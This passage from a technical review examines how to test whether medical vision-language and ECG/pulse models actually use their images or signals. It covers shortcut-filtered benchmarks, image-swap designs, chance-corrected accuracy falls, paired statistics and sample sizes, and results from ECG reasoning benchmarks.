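Such a filter deletes many questions by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the questions, so the filter would delete nearly half even if none contained a clue. It also removes questions that a model could answer equally well from the text or the image. On MicroVQA, the remaining questions are so hard that the three models score close to the 20% expected from guessing even with the images, and these questions therefore hardly measure visual skill.

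Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are only for comparing the models used in the filtering. They report that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place and were only about 1 or 2 points apart after filtering. Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout.

MMMU-Pro excludes questions that older text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, which are newer than this filter, still answered between 45% and 50% of the remaining questions correctly without images, about twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

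One reason is that newer models know more. Another is that public questions end up in training data, so Asadi and colleagues expect each new public set to be out of date by the next generation of models. They found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests the model had learned something about those benchmarks. They recommend private or regularly updated questions.

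Benchmark creators often look for shortcuts by telling a model to guess without the image. That instruction tends to lower the score, so their filters will miss some questions that the model can answer from the text.

### Pairing real findings with invented ones

Another repair keeps the images and adds questions. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 medical images. ProbMed pairs each question about a finding in an image with a question about a finding that isn't there. For a brain CT scan, for example, the real finding is an expansive lesion and the invented one is a type of calcification. A model gets credit only if it answers "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

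GPT-4o answered 76.3% of the individual questions correctly but only 55.6% of the pairs. Most of this drop follows from the stricter scoring, although Yan and colleagues treat it as a sign of vulnerability. A model that answers 76.3% of questions correctly, with unrelated errors, would get both questions in a pair right about 58% of the time (0.763²).

The differences between types of question are more informative. GPT-4o got 97.0% of the pairs about the type of scan right, but only 29.3% of the pairs about findings. Yan and colleagues calculate that random guessing would get 35.7% of the findings pairs right. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures mainly show how the test works.

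ProbMed's weakness is that it keeps the image fixed and changes the question, so a text-only model can give a different answer to each question. If the model says "Yes" to findings that are common for that kind of scan and "No" to unusual ones, it will get many pairs right without using the image. The invented findings are drawn at random, so nothing ensures that they are as plausible as the real ones. The main results include no text-only control to measure how well this strategy would score.

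An opposite-label swap rules this out because the question stays the same. A test can also combine the two designs by taking two patients, each with a finding that the other lacks, and asking about both findings for both patients. A text-only model that gives consistent answers will get exactly two of the four questions right, however plausible the findings sound.

### Questions that nobody can repair

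Better questions can't fix every failure. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open questions that refer to an image, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any image. The models, all now about a year old or older, described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt in more than 60% of their answers on average. A standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

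These questions have no answer options and no hidden clue to the right answer. A model that invents an image has made a mistake, whatever the quality of the question. This is true even when its final answer is correct, because the description supporting that answer is false. The newer commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested asked for a better image when they received a grey one, so this failure may have become less common.

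Advocates of replacement tests also reply that a clean question set measures a model's ability on that set, while a hospital needs to know how the model handles its doctors' questions. Those questions come with symptoms, test results and suspected diagnoses, and the hospital can't discard three quarters of them. A model may read images well when it has nothing else to go on, yet follow the patient's history when the two disagree. Replacing the images in the hospital's own cases can reveal this reliance on the history, which a high score on questions without clues can't show.

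The two approaches are most useful together. If the questions are meant to contain no clues in their text, accuracy clearly above chance after the image or signal is removed suggests that the model has memorized questions or found clues that the authors missed. Repeating the removal test on each new model also shows when a clean question set has gone out of date.

Question audits, in turn, find shortcuts inside the image, which can look like visual skill in a removal test. Wang and colleagues describe an abdominal X-ray that shows a filter in a large vein, with the filter's brand name printed on the image. A model identified the filter correctly with the X-ray and answered incorrectly without it. A removal test would count that as successful use of the image, although the model may only have read the brand name. To find out, a tester would have to erase the name and leave the filter in place.

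## What a fall in accuracy should be compared with

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when a tester replaces the images. Whether that is a large fall depends on what a model could score without any image, and on how far accuracy would fall in the same test for a perfect reader, an imaginary model that always reports correctly what its image shows. Neither figure necessarily equals the chance level.

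### What a perfect reader would score

Suppose a tester asks the same yes-or-no question about many patients, and "Yes" is correct for a fraction p of them. The tester replaces each image but still marks the answers against the original patients' labels.

- Under a same-label swap, the new label always matches the old one, so a perfect reader scores 100%.
- Under an opposite-label swap, the labels never match, so it scores 0%.
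- Under a random swap, both patients have the finding with probability p × p, and neither has it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). A perfect reader scores p² + (1 − p)².

When half the correct answers are "Yes" (p = 0.5), a model that reads every image correctly scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 50% after a random swap, the same as guessing. At p = 0.9, it scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, a fall of only 18 points. Always answering "Yes" would then score 90% both before and after the swap, so a tester who compared only the scores after the swap would rank it above the model that reads every image correctly.

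The share p must be calculated separately for each question. Suppose half the questions are about a finding that 90% of patients have, and half are about one that 10% have. "Yes" is correct for 50% of the whole set, but under a random swap a perfect reader scores 82% on each half and so 82% overall. The formula also assumes that the replacements come from the same pool of patients. If they come from another pool, in which a share r has the finding, the score is p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r). When every original image shows the finding, as in MS-CXR, this equals r.

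For multiple-choice questions, the score under a random swap is the sum of the squares of each option's share of the correct answers. If five options are correct equally often, the score is 5 × 0.2² = 20%, the same as chance. If one option is correct for 60% of patients and the other four for 10% each, the score is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%, while always choosing the most common option scores 60%.

This works only if the new image fits one of the options. When a question about a rash arrives with a chest X-ray, no option is right and a perfect reader should refuse to answer, so the score depends on how the model handles unanswerable questions. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (Wang, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 2,000 four-option questions from PMC-VQA. The model scored 51.70% with the original images, 36.45% with no image and 31.25% with images from other questions.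 Accuracy fell further with the wrong image than with no image, perhaps because the wrong image sometimes led the model to choose a wrong option.

Accuracy fell by 15.25 points with no image and by 20.45 points with another image. After fine-tuning, the first fall grew to 16.60 points and the second shrank to 18.25. A tester could conclude that the image had become more useful or less useful, depending on the comparison, although both changes are small.

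### Scoring against the new patient's label

Marking each answer against the label of the image the model actually received removes much of this confusion. The table shows the expected scores under a random swap for a perfect reader, a constant answer and a guesser. The guesser ignores the image and answers "Yes" for a randomly chosen share p of patients.

| Share of "Yes" (p) | Model | Original image | Swapped, original label | Swapped, new label |
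|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Perfect reader | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Constant "Yes" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | Guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Perfect reader | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.9 | Constant "Yes" | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9 | Guesser | 82% | 82% | 82% |

After the swap, the perfect reader and the guesser have the same expected score against the original labels, whatever p is. Only the perfect reader scores 100% against the new labels.

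When answers are marked against the new images' labels, a fall in accuracy has the opposite meaning. A model that reads the new images as well as the old ones keeps its accuracy, while one that takes its answers from somewhere else may lose some. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma-27B chest radiographs with their written reports, then replaced only the radiograph, usually with another one of the same patient. Accuracy against the labels for each radiograph's own study was 64.8% with the original and 58.9% with the replacement. A model that relied on the report would lose accuracy in this way, because the report still described the original radiograph.

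That fall of 5.9 points looks small partly because the swap changed the correct answer in only 9,347 of 44,786 trials. In those trials, 61.3% of the answers went from right to wrong and 34.4% went from wrong to right. The model's scores also need to be compared with a constant answer, because giving the more common answer every time would have scored 79.6%, well above the model's score with either image. The model did better than a constant answer on balanced accuracy, scoring 71.7% with the original images, although the report could have supplied much of the information.

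An opposite-label swap reverses the shares of "Yes" and "No" labels, so it also changes the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem.

### Why a random swap gives a smaller fall

The calculation can also include a model's mistakes. Let s be the model's sensitivity and t its specificity, and suppose it reads the replacements as accurately as the originals. Under an opposite-label swap scored against the original labels, accuracy on the "Yes" patients falls from s to 1 − t, because their replacements come from "No" patients and the model answers "Yes" only by mistake. Accuracy on the "No" patients falls by the same amount, from t to 1 − s. Overall accuracy therefore falls by s + t − 1, whatever the value of p. This is the Youden index, which the swap specificity premium (SSP) also measures.

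A random swap is a mixture. The new patient has the opposite label with probability 2p(1 − p) and the same label otherwise. Same-label replacements leave the expected accuracy unchanged, so

expected fall under a random swap = 2p(1 − p) × (s + t − 1).

MedGemma-1.5-4B's SSP on chest radiographs was close to 30. If a model has a Youden index of 30 points, its accuracy falls by 30 points under an opposite-label swap. Under a random swap, its accuracy falls by 15 points if p = 0.5, but by only 5.4 points if p = 0.9. A model that makes substantial use of the image can therefore show only a small fall under a random swap.

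In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) noticed a related problem in general multimodal models. They argue that replacements from the same class and from a different class push the score in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel. They propose reporting the two kinds of replacement separately, which is possible whenever the tester has labels.

### Correcting the fall for chance

A fall of 20 points means more for a model that was 25 points above chance than for one that was 70 points above it. As an illustration, a tester could calculate

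chance-corrected fall = (original accuracy − replaced accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance).

Dividing the fall in accuracy by the model's original above-chance accuracy gives the share of that accuracy that the replacement removes. Wang's untrained model scored 26.70 points above chance, which was 25%. Its accuracy fell by 20.45 points with another image, or 77% of the above-chance accuracy, and by 15.25 points with no image, or 57%.

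*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) introduced the closest published measure, the perceptual score, for general multimodal models. It also starts with the fall in accuracy under a random swap. One version divides that fall by 100% minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which makes tasks with different base rates easier to compare. The other divides it by the model's original accuracy, so that a stronger model doesn't get a higher score just for being stronger. If always giving the most common answer scores about 25% on Wang's questions, the two versions give 27% and 40%, so the same experiment can yield 27%, 40% or 77%, depending on the denominator.

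The chance-corrected fall is misleading in at least three situations:

- **The model is close to chance.** A fall from 53% to 51% on balanced yes-or-no questions is a chance-corrected fall of 67%. A fall from 90% to 70% is only 50%.
- **The model refuses without the image.** On the 175 image-dependent questions from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 46.3% with the image and 3.4% without it. The chance-corrected fall is 42.9/26.3 = 163%, which can't be a share of anything.
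- **One answer is much more common.** With p = 0.9, a perfect reader's chance-corrected fall under a random swap is 18/50 = 36%. With p = 0.5, it is 100%.

Replacing chance with the constant answer's accuracy doesn't solve the last problem. With p = 0.9, the perfect reader's result becomes 18/10 = 180%. The first version of the perceptual score has the same denominator here, so it also gives 180%. Gat and colleagues say scores above 100% are possible but unlikely, and none occurred in their experiments. But on a single yes-or-no question with uneven answers, a perfect reader would always score above 100%. Dividing by the perfect reader's fall, 2p(1 − p), gives a perfect reader 100% at any p and gives an imperfect model its Youden index.

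Gu and colleagues apply a chance correction to the text-only score instead. They calculate (accuracy − 20)/80 and count anything below chance as zero. GPT-5's 37.7% becomes 22%, and GPT-4o's 3.4% becomes 0%, the best possible result on this scale. The corrected score measures how well a model does above chance using only the text, but a model can score 0% either because it finds no clues or because it refuses to guess.

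When questions have different numbers of options, the accuracy expected from chance also differs. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark about the audiovisual arts, corrects for this on each question by calculating (score − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of options and the score is 1 or 0. A correct answer counts as 1 regardless of K, but a wrong answer counts as −1 when there are two options and −1/9 when there are ten.

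### Chance, a constant answer or a text-only control

Chance is a good baseline when the text contains no clues to the answer. For example, *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports that five models given black images scored close to chance (23.8%) on GMAI-MMBench, a medical multiple-choice benchmark. On many other test sets, a model can do much better than chance without the image, so the baseline has to be higher.

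The table compares the accuracy of MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only control in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, with the accuracy of always answering "Yes" and of always answering "No". The last two follow from the numbers of "Yes" and "No" labels in each part.

| Questions | Number | Text-only control | "Yes" throughout | "No" throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, always present (MS-CXR) | 452 | 91.8% | 100% | 0% |
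| Findings, present or absent (MIMIC-CXR) | 1,400 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| Sentences from reports | 696 | 46.1% | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| All questions | 2,548 | 55.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The control scores higher on the full set than both constant answers and two of the multimodal models, but on each part of the set it scores lower than the better constant answer for that part. It does well overall because it answers "Yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, which suits the MS-CXR questions, and answers "No" more often to the sentences. It scores 91.8% on the MS-CXR questions, where always answering "Yes" would score 100%.

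The control also doesn't show how accurate a model could be using the text alone. Answering "Yes" to every question about a finding and "No" to every question about a sentence would be right 1,678 times out of 2,548, or 65.9%. That is higher than Qwen3-VL-32B's 65.0% and 2.9 points below the 68.8% of Gemma-4-26B, the best multimodal model. In *VQA*, Agrawal and colleagues already used the baseline of choosing the most common answer for each type of question. It requires knowing which answers are common, which a model can learn from training questions of the same kind.

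Balanced accuracy gives a clearer comparison. On the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions, the control's balanced accuracy was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected of any model that receives only the question. Lotfinia and colleagues then combined these questions with the 576 sentence questions whose answers depend on the radiograph. On the combined set, the multimodal models that use the image had balanced accuracies 4.6 to 10.4 points higher than the control's, with the largest difference for Gemma-4-26B. The vision-only reference, which answered only the questions about findings, scored 16.5 points higher than the control.

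On all 696 sentence questions, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B beat the control by about 29 points in accuracy, but by only 0.9 and 0.6 points in balanced accuracy, and neither of these smaller leads was significant. Most of the sentences contain an error, so a model gains accuracy by answering "No" more often, whether or not it has checked the radiograph.

A separate control model may also differ from the tested model in medical knowledge. MedGemma-27B-text, for example, is much larger than MedGemma-1.5-4B, so their scores may differ partly for that reason. Testing the same model without its image avoids this problem, but refusals and default answers then affect the result. When questions are worded identically for patients with and without the finding, balanced accuracy makes a control unnecessary.

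### Comparing the same questions

Each question is asked with both the original and the replacement image, so a tester should compare the answers in pairs. In Wang's experiment, swapping the images turned 581 of the 2,000 answers from right to wrong and 172 from wrong to right. The other 1,247 stayed right or stayed wrong. Accuracy therefore fell by (581 − 172)/2,000 = 20.45 percentage points.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the uncertainty from these differences rather than from the two averages. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, so the variance is the share of pairs in which the result changed, minus the square of the fall. Here it is 0.3765 − 0.2045² = 0.335, which gives a 95% interval from 17.9 to 23.0 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the interval to 17.5 to 23.4 points, and matching the precision of the paired comparison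 would then require about 2,780 questions.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, likewise uses only the pairs that changed. The choice of version matters for small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the widely known exact version detects real differences noticeably less often than the ordinary large-sample version or a variant called mid-p.

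Even with pairing, the questions aren't independent, because several may concern the same patient, and a radiograph that is hard to read can make all of them harder. Miller found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. One can account for it by resampling whole patients, with all their questions, and recalculating the score each time. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 1,608 patients. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues had 44,786 trials but only 293 patients, and their interval for the 64.8% accuracy runs from 63.5% to 66.2%, about three times as wide as it would be if all the trials were independent. Wang resampled individual questions, although the 2,000 questions share 1,440 images, so those intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

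### Refusals and repeated replacements

Whether refusals are excluded or counted as wrong can change the conclusion. MedGemma-27B-text declined 251 of the 696 sentence questions. Its accuracy on the full set was 55.3% with refusals excluded and 49.8% with refusals counted as wrong, and the score from always answering "No" falls between the two. Wang counts every output without a readable answer as wrong. A tester can report both scores, along with the refusal rate for each condition. If refusals are excluded, the comparison should include only questions the model answered in both conditions, so that both scores cover the same questions.

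Using one replacement per case also makes the results depend partly on chance, because a particular new image may be unusually hard or easy. Gat and colleagues used five random replacements per case, and *Adapt or Calibrate?* used three. Lotfinia and colleagues drew only one for each label. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues repeated one comparison with two new draws, and the result moved by at most 0.34 points. The choice of replacement therefore made little difference there, though it could matter more in a set of 40 questions.

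Extra replacements can't make up for too few questions. Miller gives a similar example, in which a model answers each question several times. Asking twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The tester should average the results for each question before calculating the uncertainty, because counting five replacements of one image as five independent cases would make the result look more precise than it is.

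Some answers may change even when the image doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Lotfinia and colleagues had a small check of this kind because 88 pairs of radiograph and finding appeared more than once in their audit. Six of the eight systems repeated their answers for all 88 pairs, Gemma-4-26B for 87 and DeepSeek-R1-7B for 84. Random variation was therefore too rare to explain the audit's large flip rates.

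### When a small fall counts as no fall

A fall that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially in a small test. To claim that a replacement makes no important difference, a tester has to choose an equivalence margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies within it. This is usually a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

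Lotfinia and colleagues set a margin of 10 points for comparing systems with the text-only control. Qwen3-VL-32B led the control by 7.7 points in balanced accuracy, with a 90% interval from 5.6 to 9.6, so it is both equivalent to the control by their rule and significantly better than it. A margin of 10 points is too generous for deciding whether a model uses its image, because a model with a real lead of 7 points can pass as equivalent to one that receives no image. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues set no margin, so they don't claim equivalence where they found no clear difference.

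### How many questions a 5-point fall requires

Miller's sample-size formula shows how large a test has to be. For a paired comparison with one answer per condition, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − f²) / f²,

where f is the fall and d is the share of questions that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

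Take a 5-point fall, so f = 0.05, and suppose that d is 0.3765, as in Wang's experiment. The test needs 7.85 × 0.374/0.0025, or about 1,175 questions. The answer depends heavily on d:

| Share of questions that change (d) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 150 |
| 10% | 306 |
| 37.65% | 1,175 |
| 50% | 1,562 |

The lowest count assumes that every change is from right to wrong. The highest applies if accuracy falls from 55% to 50% and the two answers to each question are unrelated. A small pilot test can estimate d. If grouping by patient makes the standard error 1.5 times as large, the number of questions must rise by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 1,175 to about 2,640.

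By the same formula, a benchmark of 100 questions, the size Zafar and colleagues used, can reliably detect only falls of about 17 points or more when d is 0.3765. A random swap with p = 0.9 would cause a fall that large only if the model read its inputs almost perfectly.

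## Whether signal models read the waveform

Models that interpret physiological signals can also answer from the text, and much of the evidence comes from ECGs. A standard ECG usually records ten seconds of heartbeats in twelve leads, each from a different direction. Each normal beat produces a small P wave as the heart's upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as they recover. Doctors look at the shapes of these waves and the intervals between them. A PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex) of more than 200 milliseconds indicates first-degree AV block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers. Diagnosing left bundle branch block requires several findings, including a wide QRS complex and notched peaks in the leads that face the heart's left side.

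Some models receive the ECG as a plot and process it like any other image. Others receive the sampled values directly. A ten-second, twelve-lead recording at 250 samples per second per lead contains 30,000 values. One version of the model in *ELF* converts all 30,000 into a single token, while another cuts the recording into 50 pieces of 0.2 seconds and makes one token from each.

Replacement tests work with either format, but a blank ECG input is ambiguous. An all-zero signal is a flat line, and a flat line in every lead can mean that the patient's heart has stopped. A model that reads the waveform could reasonably report an emergency instead of a missing recording.

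### How the text gives the answer away

*De-biased Multimodal Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2024) offers a causal explanation of why ECG models learn to answer from the text. How ill a patient is affects both the question and the answer. For example, a doctor is more likely to ask about a dangerous rhythm when the patient is very ill, and a very ill patient is more likely to have one. The question therefore predicts the answer, although neither causes the other, and a model can learn this correlation without using the ECG.

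That argument fits questions that doctors ask about their own patients. Many ECG question sets are instead generated from templates, so the clues depend on how the researchers built the set. Sometimes the prompt contains the answer. OpenTSLM, a family of models that take numerical time series, was trained and tested with background notes on each recording. According to *ELF*, these notes can mention extra heartbeats or a pacemaker. Some of the questions ask about extra heartbeats.

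### Question-only and signal-only models

In *ECG-QA*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) built what they believe is the first question-answering dataset for ECGs. They filled 70 templates with findings from cardiologists' annotations and computer measurements, and worded the test questions differently from the training questions. They then trained separate models that received only the question, only the ECG, or both.

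The table gives the share of questions about a single ECG that each model answered exactly right. The second column shows the score from always giving the most common answer to that type of question.

| Type of question | Most common answer | Question only | ECG only | Best model with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| Choice between findings | 31.2% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 57.1% |
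| Open | 23.2% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 41.0% |

The ECG clearly helps when a model chooses between findings, where the best model leads the question-only model by 26 points, compared with only 7 points on yes-or-no questions. The newer model in *ECG-LLM* scores 68.3% on the choice questions and 76.7% on the yes-or-no questions, but its lead over always giving the most common answer is also much larger on the choice questions.

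On yes-or-no questions, the question-only model was no more accurate than always giving the most common answer. But its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, was 0.629, while chance would give 0.5, so the wording of the questions still contained some information about the answers.

The ECG-only scores are harder to interpret. A model that doesn't receive the question has to give the same answer for a recording whether the question is about rhythm or an old heart attack, so its low scores don't mean that the recordings contain little information.

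### The pulse recordings

*PulseLM* makes the same comparison with pulse recordings from 16 public collections and questions about heart rate, blood pressure, rhythm, stress and other topics. Averaged over the collections, the question-only model scored 56.7%, two signal-only models scored 45.5% and 42.6%, and the best language model scored 72.8%. One signal-only model scored 9.6% on a collection that has only one question, with two possible answers, almost certainly because it kept giving answers that belong to other questions.

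The results on individual collections make it less certain that the best model uses the signal, even though its 16-point lead over the question-only model looks like good evidence that it does. The researchers connected each of four language models to two signal encoders, Papagei and PulsePPG. The table shows five of the collections.

| Collection and question | Question only | All four models with Papagei | Four models with PulsePPG |
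|---|---|---|---|
| EarSet, heart rate | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.6–90.7% |
| DALIA, heart rate | 83.7% | 83.7% | 84.5–86.2% |
| AFPPGECG, atrial fibrillation | 86.1% | 86.1% | 84.5–85.9% |
| WESAD, stress | 18.3% | 39.5% | 43.7–49.7% |
| MIMIC PERform, atrial fibrillation | 48.8% | 49.9% | 62.9–75.0% |

With Papagei, all four language models got exactly the same score on nine of the 16 collections, including these five. Four different models are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes if they are reading the waveform. Most likely, they all gave the same fixed answer to every question of a given kind.

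If so, the question-only model understates what the text alone can achieve. On the nine collections, the best model averages 72.1%, which is 13 points above the question-only model's 58.9% but only 2.4 points above the repeated scores' average of 69.7%. The question-only model was a simple classifier trained on the output of a fixed text encoder, and on some collections it seems to have been worse than the language models at finding the most common answer.

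A test on unfamiliar collections has the same problem. Of the models trained on the WildPPG collection, the best scored 88.5% on EarSet and the question-only model scored 72.3%. But a question-only model trained on another collection, VitalDB, also scored 88.5%.

The results for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) on MIMIC PERform are the clearest sign that some of the models use the pulse. The two answers are about equally common there, so always giving the same answer scores about 50%. The four models with PulsePPG scored 13 to 25 points higher. A replacement test would be a more direct check for the other collections, because it would give the same language model another person's pulse instead of comparing separately trained models.

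### A missing ECG and a mismatched one

Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, did replace the recordings. They collected more than 6,400 cases from two ECG collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, covering 17 diagnoses, with roughly equal numbers of patients with and without most of them. Each case starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this ECG suggest the presence of first-degree AV block?" The model then works through every finding the diagnosis requires, in four steps:

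1. It chooses the criterion that a doctor would check, such as the width of the QRS complex.
2. It decides whether the finding is present in this ECG.
3. It locates the evidence by choosing the leads that show it, the stretch of the recording where it appears, or the range that contains the measurement.
4. It decides whether the diagnosis is confirmed, ruled out or in need of further findings.

The correct answers come from a program that marks and measures the waves. Oh and colleagues kept only cases where the program's answer matched the collection's own label and removed borderline ones, so the remaining cases are clear-cut.

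They repeated the test without the ECG, then with an ECG from a case with a different diagnosis, scoring the answers against the original case both times. The table gives the results on PTB-XL. GEM and ECG-R1-RL are specialized ECG models, and Gemini 3 Flash is a general commercial model, now about a year old. "Whole chain" is the share of cases in which the model got every step right, and "depth" is the average number of steps completed per finding, out of four.

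| Model | ECG | First diagnosis | Whole chain | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1-RL | Right one | 85.86% | 6.42% | 1.79 |
| ECG-R1-RL | None | 50.06% | 0.39% | 1.51 |
| ECG-R1-RL | Mismatched | 54.15% | 3.44% | 1.51 |
| GEM | Right one | 84.40% | 4.35% | 1.34 |
| GEM | None | 55.35% | 2.17% | 1.03 |
| GEM | Mismatched | 54.90% | 1.82% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Right one | 63.72% | 6.84% | 2.08 |
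| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 55.12% | 2.50% | 1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mismatched | 55.54% | 5.35% | 1.85 |

On PTB-XL, the correct first answer is "Yes" for 1,377 cases and "No" for 1,707, so answering "No" every time scores 55.35%. No strategy based only on the name of the diagnosis could do better, because none of the 17 diagnoses has more positive than negative cases. Without the ECG, GEM scored exactly 55.35% on PTB-XL and 50.73% on MIMIC-IV-ECG, where always answering "No" also scores exactly 50.73%, so it almost certainly answered "No" every time.

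ECG-R1-RL scored 85.86%, 30 points more than it could have scored from the text alone. This is strong evidence that the ECG affects its diagnoses, even without an input-replacement test. But only six of the 19 models in the benchmark scored more than 5 points above what always answering "No" would score on PTB-XL, and four of those were specialized ECG models.

ECG-R1-RL, one of the specialized models, was trained on recordings from both collections, so a drop in its accuracy when a recording is replaced may reflect memorized diagnoses rather than an ability to read the waveform. Testing it on cases from a hospital outside the training data would help rule this out.

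### What the mismatched ECG leaves open

The score with a mismatched ECG can't distinguish a model that reads the waveform from one that ignores it and always answers "No". An ECG from a case with a different diagnosis usually won't show the condition in the question, so a model that read every substitute perfectly would answer "No" nearly every time. Either model would score about 55% against the original labels. Oh and colleagues describe the score as a collapse to near random chance, but even a perfect reader would score close to 50% after the swap.

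Marking each answer against the substitute's own label would help only if some of the substitutes showed the condition, because otherwise a model that always answered "No" would score 100%. The benchmark already contains confirmed cases with and without each diagnosis, so a tester could ask each question about one case with the diagnosis and one without. A model that ignored the ECG would then average 50%, while ECG-R1-RL should do about as well as it did with the original recordings if it reads the substitutes equally well.

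The same problem affects the later steps. The substitute ECG has its own PR interval and wave shapes, so an answer that describes it correctly can be marked wrong. An answer can also be marked right by coincidence, because two patients often both lack a finding. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Flash completed 5.35% of the chains with the wrong ECG, not far below its 6.84% with the right one.

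### Right diagnosis, wrong wave

The individual steps show where the models fail. The table compares the accuracy of two models with that of two physicians, a general practitioner and an internal medicine specialist, on the same 73 of the PTB-XL cases.

| Question | ECG-R1-RL | Gemini 3 Flash | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 84.9% | 67.1% | 86.3% (both) |
| Choosing the criterion | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100% (both) |
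| Whether the finding is present | 73.1% | 61.0% | 89.6% and 93.4% |
| Choosing the leads | 53.7% | 68.3% | 97.6% and 100% |
| Locating the wave | 25.7% | 53.3% | 100% and 99.4% |
| Choosing the measurement range | 29.9% | 36.4% | 95.3% and 100% |

ECG-R1-RL was nearly as accurate as the physicians on the first diagnosis, but it located waves about as accurately as guessing would. For a question about a QRS complex, the four options are a segment with that complex, a P wave, a T wave and another stretch without a QRS complex, so a guess is right 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was much worse than ECG-R1-RL at the first diagnosis but much better at locating waves.

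A likely reason for ECG-R1-RL's results is that the diagnosis and the details need different information. Left bundle branch block changes how every beat looks in several leads, so a model can recognize the pattern without knowing where any wave begins or ends. Oh and colleagues likewise conclude that the models use the ECG for a general impression of the diagnosis. Training can encourage this because, in many ECG datasets, a language model wrote the explanations from the diagnosis and a machine-generated report, typically without access to the signal. A model trained on them can learn to produce the textbook description whatever the recording shows.

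Unfamiliar instructions also explain some of the failures. Even when the prompt supplied every correct finding, ECG-R1-RL reached the right final diagnosis in only 22.6% of the PTB-XL cases, less than the 33.7% from random answering. It often chose "further findings are required" although nothing was missing. When the researchers offered only "Yes" and "No", its accuracy rose to about 90%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.0% with the original instructions but still chose the right measurement range only about a third of the time, so unfamiliar instructions don't explain all the failures.

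The whole-chain scores also understate the models' accuracy on individual steps. A chain averages about 11 questions, so a model that got each one right 80% of the time, independently, would complete only 8.6% of the chains (0.8¹¹). The physicians completed 56% and 71%.

Depth has a different weakness because a model can earn much of the score without an ECG. Choosing the criterion takes only textbook knowledge. A model that always passed this step and then guessed whether the finding was present would average at least 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 steps. ECG-R1-RL averaged 1.51 without an ECG and 1.79 with the right one, so the recording added about a quarter of a step. The physicians averaged 3.47 and 3.73 steps on their sample. The models' accuracy at locating waves and choosing measurements with a missing or mismatched ECG would be more useful, but the replacement results include only the summary scores.

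GEM made the unusual mistake of relying on the ECG when the prompt already supplied all the findings needed for the diagnosis. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.3% from the text alone, but GEM's accuracy fell from 67.3% with the right ECG to 30.5% without one. A large fall like this shows that the ECG affects the model's answers, even if the task can be done without it.

### Noise and flat lines

*ELF* includes a simpler test that removes the ECG in three ways. Its best model scored 58.55% with the normal ECG, 39.94% with the question alone, 39.78% with zeros in place of the ECG and 37.84% with random noise. Zeros and noise are unlike anything in the model's training, which could itself lower the score, but the question-only result is about the same, so the ECG seems to be worth about 19 points. The paper cautions that these results alone "do not establish ECG signal understanding". The drops in score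 don't show which waveform features the model used, or whether it would give the right answer for another patient's ECG.

The 39.94% is also a useful baseline for other models. *ELF* lists accuracies on the same question set for eight versions of OpenTSLM and for SLIP, another signal-language model. Eight of those nine scored below 39.94% even with the ECG. In the reasoning benchmark, one version of OpenTSLM also scored 54.15% on the first diagnosis for PTB-XL, slightly below the score for always answering "No".

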